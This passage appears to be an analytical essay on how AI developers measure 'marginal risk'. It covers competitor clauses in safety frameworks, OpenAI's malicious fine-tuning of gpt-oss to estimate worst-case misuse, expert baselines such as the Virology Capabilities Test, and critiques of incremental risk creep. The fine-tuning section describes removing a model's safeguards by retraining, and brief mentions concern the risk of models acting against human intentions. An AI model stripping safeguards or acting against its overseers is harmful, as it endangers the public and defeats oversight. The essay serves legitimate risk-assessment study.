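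*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) distinguishes a pre-AI baseline from a post-AI baseline, which includes "the most risk-enabling models already available". The most risk-enabling model is not necessarily the most capable. A highly capable closed model with strong safeguards may help an attacker less than a mediocre open-weight model that refuses no requests, and in that case the open-weight model sets the baseline.

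Chen and Alaga reviewed the safety policies of AI developers and found that the developers did not consistently specify their baseline. This makes a phrase such as "no significant uplift" hard to interpret. It could mean that a model adds little to web search, which would be reassuring about AI in general, or that it adds little to a dangerous model released last month.

Chen and Alaga were wary of the drift towards post-AI baselines because of risk creep, but they did not ask companies to abandon such baselines. They recommended that developers state which kind of baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind a risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk from all models by the time it becomes unacceptable.

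### What companies count as already available

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London nonprofit, reviewed the thirteen safety frameworks that organisations had published by October 2025 and found that at least six included comparisons with competitors, explicitly or by implication (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*). Three of the six, published by Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in February 2025, take existing tools into account when assessing the model itself.

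Meta's wording is the most demanding. The company sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it has identified, and a model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that no model reaches the critical threshold if an equally capable one is available, because an attacker could use that one instead. Even a large advance might not reach it. If 9% of novices already succeed with an open-weight model, the attack can occur without a new model that would raise the figure to 30%. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

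Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift" a model provides over currently available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". This is a post-AI baseline, and because it covers what is "currently" available, it changes as new tools and models are released. The uplift comparison is only one part of a broader assessment, so a small uplift does not automatically clear a model.

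Amazon asks whether a model helps attackers materially more than "other publicly available research or existing tools" do. A chatbot is surely an existing tool by now, but Amazon's only example is internet search, and its wording doesn't make clear whether chatbots count. In the invented example, the new model's uplift is six points if Amazon means search engines and one point if it also means chatbots.

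### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also adopted provisions that apply if a competitor releases a dangerous model without adequate protection. The table shows the provisions in force in October 2025, including one that Anthropic has since dropped.

| Policy | Trigger | What the company may change | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability, without comparable safeguards | Its own safeguards in that area | Rigorous confirmation of the facts; no meaningful increase in overall risk; a public announcement; safeguards still stronger than the other developer's, with evidence |
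| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Its own required safeguards | Acknowledgement of the overall risk from AI; a major effort to persuade the US government to regulate |
| Google, September 2025 | Publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security | The recommended level of security for a model's weights | None in the clause itself |

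When OpenAI introduced its clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model of "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's earlier policy had ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. Fortune was right that the clause covers Critical models, but a rival's release is not enough by itself. The rival must also lack comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must meet all four conditions in the table.

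The last of those conditions, that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's, is the most useful. Unlike Anthropic's 2025 clause, it limits how far a company can lower its safeguards, so two companies with the same rule could not take turns undercutting each other.

OpenAI also lets competitors' models influence its decisions in another, less noticed way. Under its normal procedure, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One of the four things the group considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models from other developers and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The condition about a public announcement applies only when OpenAI formally adjusts its requirements, so a competitor's weak safeguards could affect the group's judgment without anyone outside the company hearing about it.

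Anthropic and Google reached their 2025 wording from opposite directions. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with the government. Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024. Google started with broader wording, writing in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept the argument that some protections lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them.

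Google's clause is the easiest to defend because it concerns theft, and nobody needs to steal a model when an equally capable one is free to download. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to follow the same logic. According to Williams and colleagues, it appears to let companies compare their models with open ones when choosing security measures, but does not make clear whether they may do so for safety measures such as filters.

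### Can a company judge its rivals?

All of these clauses assume that a company can find out how dangerous a rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. Williams and colleagues doubt this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, it had not yet established whether its own model had definitely passed the relevant threshold. A company assessing a rival's model may have to rely on published scores from tests that differ from its own. It may also be unable to see the rival's safeguards, since developers keep some of them confidential and others cannot be detected from a model's answers.

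A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates its protections has a reason to lower its own safeguards, and commercial pressure favours both mistakes. Joint testing would help, and some companies have collaborated on evaluations. The problem is much smaller for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them and they have no hidden filters on a company's servers. A company that wants to use a post-AI baseline honestly would therefore do best to compare against an open-weight model.

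Williams and colleagues also point out how unusual this practice is. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Europe's GAMAB rule for transport also compares new systems with existing ones, but it uses the state of the art as a minimum standard, while the AI clauses use the least protected comparable model as the reference. This is partly because an attacker can pick the weakest of several models, which can make the safeguards on the others pointless, whereas a railway's safety measures still protect its passengers if another railway is careless. Whether attackers would switch models so easily depends on conditions that vary from one harm to another.

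### Two baselines in one policy

OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with the tools available at a fixed date, and considers competitors' models only afterwards, when it decides how much protection is worthwhile. It rates a biological capability as High by comparison with the tools of 2021, however many competitors' models have the same capability. Anthropic's 2025 policy had the same structure. Its threshold referred to the online resources of 2023, and its clause on safeguards referred to other developers.

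The invented example shows why this is not a contradiction. Suppose a company has to declare a model dangerous if it is at least five percentage points above web search. The new model is six points above, so the company has to declare it dangerous. It may then argue that its best filters would prevent only one success per hundred, because people could use the open-weight model instead. People outside the company can learn both facts, and can object to the conclusion without disputing the measurement. Under Meta's test, the new model would never reach the critical threshold, so the company might not make a declaration that outsiders could object to.

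OpenAI's arrangement still applies because its Preparedness Framework remains in use. The newer Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to reduce a model's remaining risk before deployment if that risk exceeds acceptable levels. It makes no exception for cases where competitors have weaker safeguards.

### Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic's policy no longer has a clause on lowering its safeguards. The version in effect since July 2026 accounts for competitors in its basic design. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which one developer pauses to make its systems safe while others carry on. The least careful developers would then determine how fast AI advances, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic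 plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic declines to commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

Anthropic's plan that does not depend on competitors is fairly strong for known chemical and biological weapons. The company commits to maintaining or improving the protections it introduced with Opus 4, which include filters, access controls and measures against theft. Under the 2025 clause, it could have weakened these protections in response to a rival.

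Marginal risk becomes important when Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own are imposing a high absolute risk across the industry, but wants to go ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small. It must then publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must all approve. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk competitors have already created.

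These rules cover disclosure and approval. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to stay more protective than the competitor it compares itself with, although the fixed protections against known weapons serve a similar purpose there.

Competitors' situations can also require Anthropic to do more. An appendix to its policy covers models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, again delaying if necessary. The weakness of these commitments is that they bind Anthropic only when it has this evidence, which it concedes it will often lack. The policy sets no comparable standard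 of evidence for arguing that competitors' models make Anthropic's own less important.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI used both kinds of comparison when considering whether to publish the weights of a language model called gpt-oss. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, so testing gpt-oss in its original state, with its refusals intact, would have revealed little about what an attacker could do with it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* introduced a harder test, *malicious fine-tuning*.

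Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on chosen material. OpenAI's researchers took the attacker's part and tried to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in two areas:

- *Biology.* They collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained gpt-oss on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The model could browse the web as it worked.
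- *Cybersecurity.* They trained gpt-oss as a coding agent on "capture-the-flag" challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

The researchers then compared the retrained versions with other closed and open-weight models on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Even after malicious fine-tuning, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might increase biological capabilities slightly but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI wrote that these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

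The comparison with o3 supported the release of gpt-oss by placing it below OpenAI's own High threshold. If o3 is below High and the retrained gpt-oss is weaker than o3, then gpt-oss is also below High, and OpenAI's policy does not require High-level safeguards. This argument would have worked even if no other open-weight model had existed. Although o3 was a recent model, the argument for biology relied on a fixed baseline from 2021.

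The comparison with other open-weight models addressed what attackers would gain by downloading the model. If they could already get a model nearly as good, the release would add little, even if OpenAI had misjudged which side of the threshold o3 was on. The two arguments fail in different circumstances, so they are more convincing together than either would be alone.

Both arguments have limits. OpenAI could monitor how people used o3, block users or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this once a model's weights are published. An open-weight model as capable as o3 would therefore have been more dangerous than o3. OpenAI would have to answer that a model below the High threshold doesn't need such protections, and that answer depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

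The phrase "worst case" is also too strong. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because the techniques keep improving. The researchers measured what they could get from gpt-oss with the techniques of mid-2025, but the weights will still be in circulation when attackers have better techniques. Once people had downloaded gpt-oss, any slight advance it made in biology became part of the baseline for the next open-weight release.

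If gpt-oss had reached the High level, the clause on competitors would have done little to help OpenAI. The company would have had to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, but safeguards inside an open-weight model last only until someone removes them with further training.

### A company's own earlier model

In the documents that companies publish with new models, many comparisons are with the company's own previous model rather than with a competitor or a fixed date. This avoids the difficulty of judging rivals, since the company has full access to both models and can run identical tests on them. It is also quick, which matters to companies that release a new model every month or two. OpenAI's policy includes this shortcut. A model derived from one that OpenAI judged to be below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant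 increase in capability.

Anthropic relied on this kind of comparison for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026. The company's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers novel ones. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, for two related reasons. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly across evaluations from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already judged to be below CB-2. Opus 5.5 also had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limited the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

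The second reason is better than the first. Similarity between two models shows only that they belong on the same side of the threshold. But if a model cannot do something that designing a novel weapon requires, that is evidence about the model itself, whatever its predecessor could do. The main evidence for Mythos 5.1 had been of this kind. When experts and non-experts tested it, it fell short in strategic judgment, producing expert-level ideas and giving well-calibrated technical advice. A single essential weakness is enough to keep a model below the threshold, so it does not matter much that Opus 5.5 retained only "several" of these weaknesses.

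However, the comparison is only as reliable as the original judgment. If Anthropic's tests had missed a third of what Mythos 5.1 could do, perhaps because the testers did not know how to get the best out of it, the same tests would probably miss about as much in Opus 5.5. Both models would get similar scores below the threshold, which would seem to confirm the original judgment. If Mythos 5.1 actually belonged above the threshold, so would Opus 5.5, and comparing them could not reveal the error.

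This matters because the judgment on Mythos 5, the model before Mythos 5.1, was close. Anthropic called its decision on novel weapons much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-funded attackers. A modest improvement does not matter when the predecessor is far below a threshold, but it could be enough to cross the threshold when the predecessor may be just below it.

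Successive comparisons can also form a chain. In May 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded overall that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable existing model. In July, Anthropic used similar reasoning to assess the risk that Claude Opus 5 might act against human intentions. It concluded that this risk was very low because Fable 5 posed very low risk, and Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying tendencies.

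Weeks later, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Opus 5 still compared with Fable 5 as it had before, but the comparison relied on a judgment about the general level of risk that Anthropic had now revised.

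The article's headline refers to a different failure, which a comparison of models would not have revealed either. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. If a company argues that a new model is safe because it has the same safeguards as the last one, any gap in those safeguards will also be present in the new model.

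Two equally capable models can also pose different risks because different people can use them. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users, while Opus 5.5 is on general release. Price matters too. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Opus 5 was faster than Fable 5 and cost half as much, though he thought it weaker at the most worrying cyber and biological tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. A lower price probably makes little difference to someone who needs a few answers about a pathogen, but it could matter a great deal to someone running thousands of automated attacks.

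Anthropic's policy provides a partial check on inherited mistakes. The company must publish a full risk report every three to six months, covering all the models it has publicly deployed. Between reports, it must provide a separate analysis of a newly deployed model only if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Several modest improvements in a row could therefore go without a separate analysis until the next full report. Even that report will repeat an old error if it relies on the old tests. Anthropic would have to test its models against something outside the chain of model-to-model comparisons to find such an error. Two candidates, the world's leading specialists and a team with only the AI models of 2023, already appear in its CB-2 threshold.

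## The case for comparing with skilled people

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is based on the assumption that a shortage of expertise is the main barrier to making them. If so, a company most needs to know whether its model can replace the missing experts. It can address that question by comparing the model with an *expert baseline*, the performance of skilled people on the same task, usually without AI. A model might triple what novices achieve with a search engine and still leave them far below the level a weapons project requires, so a comparison with web search doesn't address the question.

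Comparing a new model with experts also takes little extra work, because the experts need to take a test only once. Repeating the Active Site trial for a newer model would require at least one more group of novices. By contrast, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given the same problem in modelling and designing RNA sequences to 57 specialists since 2018, and Anthropic reuses their scores for each model it tests on the problem. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model made eight attempts, each with a two-hour limit, and performed about as well as the strongest of those specialists.

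### Could a model replace a specialist?

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 cannot stand in for a world-leading specialist. A two-hour problem covers only a small part of such a person's work, so Anthropic also asked experts to work with the model and rate how much it added. A rating of 0 means the model added nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 1 means it was comparable to a junior specialist with a year or two of experience, 3 to a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 to a world-leading expert.

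The biology experts gave a median of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third expert gave it 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4. The scale is useful because it ranks web search and several levels of human skill together, but the disagreement in chemistry shows how much a small panel's rating depends on its members.

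Anthropic and the firm Frontier Design Group also tested substitution more directly. Five teams of PhD biologists and skilled language model users had 16 hours to write a research plan for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

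However, every team used the model. The exercise suggests that a generalist with Mythos 5.1 can nearly match a specialist who also has it, but it doesn't show how a specialist would have done without the model, which is closer to the comparison in Anthropic's threshold. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task was impossible without the model, but nobody tried it.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, highlights how much Anthropic's conclusion depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. This dependence removes much of the labor savings from comparing with skilled people. Stored expert scores are easy to reuse, but they exist only for tasks short enough to set as a test. To judge whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist, Anthropic needed people to work with the new model itself.

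### How expert baselines mislead

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines for AI models and found the methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough for reliable comparisons. They recommend more care at every stage of the human test, from design to reporting, and provide a checklist. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, a company should disclose how many people took the test, their qualifications, how it recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A company without a human baseline should explain why. According to Gupta and colleagues, the standard's creators found that no model report met all the criteria.

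The word "expert" covers a wide range of people. SecureBio's World Class Biology test asks for knowledge that only a handful of leading experts have, but its human reference comes from biologists with doctorates, who averaged below 14%. A model that scores 20% beats those biologists' average but may still know far less than the few people the questions were meant for.

Small samples cause a different problem. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored every expert on World Class Biology except one, who had answered only two questions. Two questions are too few to tell whether that person knows more than the model or was lucky with the questions.

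A test may also measure a skill other than the one in its title. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, experts' scores varied considerably, probably because of differences in motivation, biological skill and coding ability. Every task required programming in Python, and models outpaced the experts most consistently in coding. The experts were most competitive on the task that needed biological creativity. A finding that models beat biologists on these tasks would therefore partly reflect the biologists' programming ability.

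Pay affects how hard people try. In Zhang's trial, most of the people doing the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. Zhang gives this as a reason to think they did not cheat, but it is also a reason to doubt that they tried as hard as someone with a strong personal goal would. The same doubt applies to any expert who takes a test for a flat fee.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

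The best-known expert baseline in this field comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, most with an image, about practical problems in a virus laboratory. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio built it. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was nearly six), and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer with a web search, along with some material it considered too hazardous.

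Virologists set the baseline by answering questions in their declared specialisms. According to Zhang, they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%.

The scoring is strict, so that result is less poor than it sounds for people working within their own specialisms. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a person or model gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect one. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get credit one time in 16 with four statements, and one time in 1,024 with ten.

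SecureBio has another explanation for the low scores. The answer key represents the consensus of a few virologists, which a single virologist often misses but a model trained on the whole field's writing can reproduce more easily. This is plausible, and it exposes a weakness in the baseline. Virologists ask their colleagues when they get stuck, according to the same account, but the rules did not allow them to. Three virologists conferring would probably score higher than one working alone, and would better represent the help available in a real laboratory.

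When SecureBio published the test in 2025, OpenAI's o3 had the highest score, 43.8%, and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had overtaken the median virologist in February 2024. In April 2026, the pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, more than any of the experts. By then, SecureBio had seen only one other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, outscore every expert. By September, Anthropic had reported 58% for Mythos 5.1.

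Open-weight models have reached similar scores. Reflection AI, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), compared its new model with twelve other open-weight models on the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the test. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Reflection's own model scored 52%. The experts scored 21.1% on those questions.

The baseline therefore no longer separates one leading model from another. SecureBio now says that frontier models in general have passed its human-expert baselines. Anthropic still treats a score of 22.1% or more as notable, although its recent models score more than twice that. Small gaps between the top scores also mean little. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

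### Why beating experts does not measure uplift

The Virology Capabilities Test compares a model with an expert. No novice uses the model, so the scores don't measure how much it would help one. Zhang measured this by giving SecureBio's tests to novices. Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science did the written tasks, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several language models.

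| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3, tested by SecureBio) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |

On the molecular biology test, the best model beat the experts by about 17 percentage points, yet novices with models scored 7 points below the experts. Anyone who looked only at the model's and experts' scores would have expected novices with models to beat the experts. On the virology test, o3 alone scored about twice as high as an expert, while novices with models scored only slightly higher than an expert. Those novices scored 22.6 points higher than novices with only the internet.

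The fivefold gap between 5.1% and 27.7% probably overstates how much models help novices with virology questions in general. SecureBio had removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, so people with only a search engine were bound to do badly on the rest.

SecureBio anticipated the objection that a novice would not know what to ask. It replied that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a beginner as far as the problems where people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance, and that the test covers those problems. But a virologist has already decided which details belong in each question, and a beginner would have to do that alone. In Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. In the Active Site trial, participants given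 models that outscored most virologists on the test completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than the controls did.

Comparing how well a model and experts answer the same questions is more informative when the model does worse. A model that cannot solve a well-described laboratory problem is unlikely to replace an experienced adviser. When a model does better than the experts, researchers still have to find out what its users can do with it.

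### Amazon's study with two comparators

Amazon used a web-search control group and an expert standard in the same study, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026. They recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for attacks in four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. In every domain except the nuclear one, participants needed at least one relevant college course, but Amazon excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the field. Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 participants:

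- *Control only.* Participants spent one day planning with public tools, which meant the internet and a traditional search engine.
- *Treatment only.* Participants spent one day planning with a pre-release Amazon model.
- *Crossover.* Participants planned with public tools on the first day, then revised their plans with the model on the second.

The design separates two kinds of uplift. *Generative uplift* is the improvement from writing a plan with the model from the start. Gupta and colleagues measured it by comparing the treatment group with everyone who had planned without the model. *Revisionist uplift* is the improvement from using the model to revise an existing plan, so they compared the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

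At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorist or criminal operations graded each plan. None of them knew whether the plan's writer had used the model, and staff had removed remarks that would have revealed this. The graders scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage and estimated its chance of success.

Amazon counted uplift as "material" if at least one of these scores rose by 10% or more of its range and the rise was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The rise had to appear in both writing and revising plans. Separately, the experts judged whether the instruction in the model-assisted plans was as good as that of someone with a doctorate and experience teaching non-experts. Amazon set the limit for this measure at 10% of plans.

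| Domain | Model-assisted plans rated expert-level or better | Material uplift over public tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model passed Amazon's limit in all four domains by the expert standard, but in only one when compared with public tools. The chemical and radiological results were almost identical by the expert standard and opposite in the comparison with public tools, so no one could have predicted the results of one comparison from the other.

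The experts applied the expert standard only to plans written with the model. Without the same ratings for the other plans, nobody can tell whether 69% is unusual. A diligent participant with a search engine might have found instruction just as good, since specialists write textbooks. The model may also have given excellent instruction that beginners failed to turn into better plans. Gupta and colleagues concluded that expert-level instruction is now a basic ability of such models and does not distinguish a dangerous domain from a less dangerous one.

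The three negative results do not prove that the model added nothing. Amazon's rule is demanding because an effect had to appear in both writing and revising. In at least one domain, the two effects were significant but in opposite directions. In the chemical domain, revising with the model improved the operational side of plans by almost enough to count as material.

The revision comparison also favours the model, because the crossover group had four extra hours on the second day and no group spent a second day revising without AI. Some of any improvement may therefore come from the extra time. Three domains still failed the test despite this advantage. The radiological result has further support, because the plans people wrote with the model from the start also had significantly better technical scores.

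Amazon responded by training the model against the radiological uses it had identified and updating its filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer exceeded the limits. If Amazon had relied only on the expert standard, it would have had equal reason to make these changes in every domain.

### When AI takes over a person's job

When an AI system takes over work that people already do, comparing it with those people measures marginal risk directly, because they would do the work if the system didn't. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who lacks an expert, because that attacker would still lack one without the model.

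*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides a method for making this comparison when nobody knows the right answers. In its example, an organisation wants a language model to replace one of the two people who score each application it receives. The organisation has no record of what the correct decisions would have been, so it cannot check either the current process or the proposed one against them.

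Chen and colleagues propose comparing the old and new systems on up to three dimensions. *Predictability* covers how consistent a system's scores are, for example when someone rewords an application without changing its meaning. *Capability* covers performance on standard tests and on the job itself, including speed and cost. *Interaction dominance* covers how the systems fare against each other in structured games, such as trying to change each other's views. One system counts as better overall only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise the organisation has to treat the two systems as incomparable and test further.

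The humans in this comparison are the organisation's usual reviewers, and the method assumes that their level of risk is tolerable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers can be inconsistent or biased and that organisations seldom measure this. If the model has learned a prejudice that the reviewers share, it will agree with them and appear safe. The paper also mentions a more reliable standard, in which three specialists each spend five hours on a document, but this would cost too much for routine use. Both the model and the usual reviewers might look poor compared with that panel.

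Driving offers a clearer outcome to count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November. A crash rate for drivers in general includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose that sober, attentive drivers had half as many injury crashes as drivers in general. Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than those drivers. The general rate suits a city that wants to know what happens when driverless cars replace ordinary traffic. Professional drivers would be a better comparator for a passenger choosing between Waymo and a taxi.

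In studies of persuasion, the right human comparator is less obvious. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated online against either another participant or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Those debaters were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that GPT-4 would beat a professional campaigner. They are a reasonable comparator for a small group that relies on amateur volunteers. A government agency that already employs skilled propagandists might gain no persuasive power from the model but still save most of their salaries, and these debates cannot measure that saving.

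## The case for judging total risk instead of the increase

In the invented example, the new model adds one percentage point to the nine that novices can already reach with an open-weight model. A regulator could know the exact increase and still not know whether the existing nine points were acceptable. The public is exposed to all ten, regardless of which company contributed them. Critics of marginal risk therefore conclude that governments and companies should base their decisions on total risk.

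### Whether "others do it too" is an excuse

David Krueger, an AI researcher who favours an indefinite pause on AI, makes the case most bluntly in *Marginal risk is BS* (April 2026). He imagines a virus laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its managers then learn that another laboratory is just as careless. Krueger writes that this obviously doesn't make their own conduct acceptable.

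The example is persuasive, but a correct calculation of marginal risk gives the same answer. If two laboratories each have a 1% chance a month of accidentally starting a pandemic, the second adds nearly a full percentage point to the monthly risk, so calling its contribution small is a miscalculation. Over a year, one laboratory has an 11% chance of starting a pandemic, and two have a 21% chance between them. Williams and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that might escape human control, where a second model with a 1% chance of disaster could double the danger.

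The excuse is harder to dismiss when one source of danger really makes another redundant. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without its mine, so the marginal risk from each is zero even though the worker has cancer. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold each company liable anyway. Five equally helpful chatbots put the public in a similar position, since removing all five might change the risk a great deal even if removing any one would change it little. The moral objection is strongest here, because marginal risk gives none of the five companies a reason to stop.

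Krueger accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but doubts that it excuses endangering everyone's lives. The excuse has a partial precedent in biosecurity research. Williams and colleagues note that people in that field occasionally treat the added risk as fairly low when several laboratories already work with a virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, so someone outside them can decide that the total risk has become too high.

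He also objects that the practice is anti-cooperative. Developers should agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and a rule that lets each of them justify its own risk by pointing to the others makes such an agreement less likely. A reader replied that developers who worry about AI instead justify their work by claiming to improve the odds of a good future. But that is a claim that their work reduces risk (a negative marginal risk), and it needs evidence just as a claim of a small increase does.

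### Ten small steps

Suppose the chance of some AI-assisted catastrophe is 1% a year, and a regulator forbids any release that raises it to more than 1.5 times its level just before the release. Ten releases follow, and each multiplies the chance by 1.1.

| Release | Yearly chance of harm | Ratio to the level just before | Ratio to the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10% | 1.1 | 1.10 |
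| 4th | 1.46% | 1.1 | 1.46 |
| 5th | 1.61% | 1.1 | 1.61 |
| 8th | 2.14% | 1.1 | 2.14 |
| 10th | 2.59% | 1.1 | 2.59 |

After *n* releases the chance is 1% × 1.1ⁿ. Each release multiplies the chance by only 1.1, well below the limit of 1.5, but the ten together multiply it by 2.6. If the regulator had applied the same limit to the total increase since the start, it would have stopped the fifth release.

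A fixed baseline still measures an increase, whereas a ceiling limits the total risk. With a ceiling of 2% a year, the regulator would stop the eighth release, or the first if the chance had started at 1.9%. The 1.5-fold limit doesn't depend on the starting level, so it would allow a rise from 30% to 45%.

Krueger also points out that developers could progress at the same pace and pass every test by splitting their progress into smaller releases. A single release that raised the risk by 60% would break the 1.5-fold limit, but two releases that each raised it by 27% would reach about the same level and pass. The risk can rise faster when there are several developers. In Krueger's example, ten companies each add 1% in a month, for a combined rise of 10%. At that pace, the risk would more than triple within a year.

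Steps this small are also almost impossible to detect. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the control group completed the core laboratory tasks. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need about 23,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement on that rate, but only about 145 to have the same chance of detecting a 2.6-fold improvement. Ten companies could each run an honest trial against the previous model, report no significant uplift, and miss a combined rise that a single trial against the original control group would probably have detected.

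### When one developer resets the baseline

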